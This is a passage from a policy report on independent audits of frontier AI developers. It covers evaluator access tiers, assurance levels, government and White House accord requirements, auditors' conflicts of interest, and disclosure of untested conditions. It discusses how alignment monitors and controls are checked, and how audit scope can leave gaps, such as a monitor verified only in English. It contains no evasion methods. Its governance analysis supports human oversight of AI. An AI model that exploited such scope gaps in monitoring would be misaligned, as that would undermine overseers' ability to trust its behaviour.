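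| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (METR) | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't block it, but may ask METR to remove narrow categories of information |
| Middle | More information than at the lowest level | The evaluator doesn't need Anthropic's approval |
| Lowest (including SecureBio) | Narrow reviews | The evaluator needs Anthropic's permission |

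At the highest level, Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR can describe the removals in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified.

At the lowest level, evaluators need the company's permission to publish, which could distort what readers see even if every report is accurate. Suppose ten evaluators carry out narrow reviews, three find serious problems, and the company allows only the other seven to publish. Readers would then see only the seven clean reports. Nobody can rule out such selection from the published reports alone. The company could solve the problem by announcing every review when it begins.

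### What Frontier AI Auditing would require

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report on the most advanced developers name any risks or types of information the auditor left out and give the reason, such as limited resources or the company's refusal to provide access. The reason affects how a reader should treat the gap. If the retailer's auditor ran out of time before testing Korean receipts, another week of work would fix that, but if the retailer refused to hand over the receipts, a buyer should ask why.

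The report would also state one of four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe Level 1 as the best current practice and want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon. They don't consider Levels 3 and 4 feasible yet.

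These levels describe how much the auditor had to trust the company, not how many conditions the auditor tested. Even a Level 4 audit conducted entirely in English would provide no direct evidence of how the agent behaves in Korean. The required list of exclusions might not reveal this gap, because it covers risks and types of information, and an auditor could complete it without mentioning the language of the tests. The proposal asks auditors to describe other limitations "where appropriate", but a fixed requirement to list languages, tools and permissions would serve buyers better.

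The company's board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. The public would get a standardised summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. If the company writes that summary, the auditor would attest that it is fair. The company could still shorten the list of exclusions to save space, so the auditor should check that list in particular.

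Brundage and colleagues also want independent groups to check whether published assessments meet the AEF-1 standard, which covers the evaluator's identity, the scope, and any limits on access or publication. Several of the roughly 45 contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from greater demand for them.

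### What governments ask for

Governments call for assessments more often than they specify what the reports must contain. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues checked whether each of 21 governance documents, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, required or recommended reporting the same nine items. Ten covered limitations, eight the integrity of the process, and two access and resources.

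Of the six sets of government rules or proposed rules in the review, only the EU's called for a statement of limitations. The researchers assessed the EU's AI Act together with the third draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and found some provision for all nine items. The voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covered every item except access and resources. The researchers grouped it with other norms rather than with regulations. South Korea's basic law on AI, which took effect in January 2026, scored zero on all nine items, so the retailer shouldn't expect it to require its auditor to list untested conditions.

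These scores are a rough guide. Each item gets a yes or a no, so a general request to discuss limitations counts as much as a demand to name every untested language. The EU score is based on a March 2025 draft, and the US score on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has revoked. The researchers acknowledge that governments also tend to add detail later through guidance and codes.

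Illinois has gone further by making an audit compulsory. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state's AI safety law calls for a profession that doesn't exist yet. Financial auditors share rules about when to qualify an opinion and when to disclaim one. Without a comparable profession, two AI auditors could both meet the legal duty and still describe the same gap very differently.

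### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes it as a one-page document with no penalties, no supervising agency and no government certification. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the accord leaves open whether the commitments will later become law.

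The signatories agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

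None of these layers requires a list of untested conditions or a public report. The accord names only the members of the board committee as readers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording, which requires the outside auditor to assess the company's controls. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a monitor works as intended on English conversations even if the company never meant it to cover Korean.

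National Law Review notes that the accord also doesn't set standards for what an auditor must test, but adds that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete. That risk is a good reason not to write a fixed list of tests into law, but a much weaker reason to leave out a duty to report what went untested, because nobody would have to rewrite that duty to cover new models and tools.

### Criticism from audit firms

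Executives who sell audits have criticised the accord for saying little about auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

Desai's main example is a developer that hires a firm for a narrow review. The firm reports favourably, and customers mistake the result for a broader endorsement of the system. This is the "expectations gap" that Brundage and colleagues describe, and it could happen even if the auditor is honest and every test is sound. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and important findings clearly. She also wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors'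 work.

The article discloses that Schellman, the firm she runs, sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter qualifications could bring it customers and keep out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules for auditors and acknowledges a similar interest, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. These interests are a reason to question claims about who should qualify as an auditor, but they don't weaken the complaint about scope, since anyone can see from the accord's four layers that it sets no minimum.

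Desai also points to a new service from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of the agent. A certificate would still need to list the languages and tools tested in each round, or buyers might assume that every round covered their own use. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers.

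### Public reports and confidential ones

Supporters of confidential reports argue that outsiders can learn more if auditors don't publish everything. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It would rather give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the material takes expertise to interpret, and that companies in other industries already show auditors confidential records under strict terms.

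Keeping a test confidential can also prevent later models from training on its tasks, and in biology the answers themselves may be dangerous to publish. A long public report may not reach its intended readers. Experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed for *Audit Cards* said policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and often read them only at a high level.

Those who favour disclosure reply that a board knows or can find out what its company excluded from an audit, but buyers, insurers and the public can't. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The letter also asks companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Such reports would help readers judge whether results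 transfer, because one evaluator may accept English results as evidence about Korean when another doesn't.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building public assessments around specific safety claims by the developer, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. Like Zhao's auditable claims, these specific claims would be easier for a buyer to compare with its own plans than a general statement that the agent is safe.

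The two sides disagree mainly about publishing evidence, and a list of audit conditions reveals very little of it. Knowing that an audit used English requests, three tools and staff approval doesn't help a reader copy the model or pass the test by memorising it. The public summary should therefore include the full list of conditions, except for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit before the company fixes them.

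Auditors also need the right to report what they could not confirm. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose the retailer's staff told an auditor that they approve refunds without reading them, and the retailer refused to confirm it. Under the same terms, the auditor could still report that the retailer had refused to confirm what staff said about the approval step.
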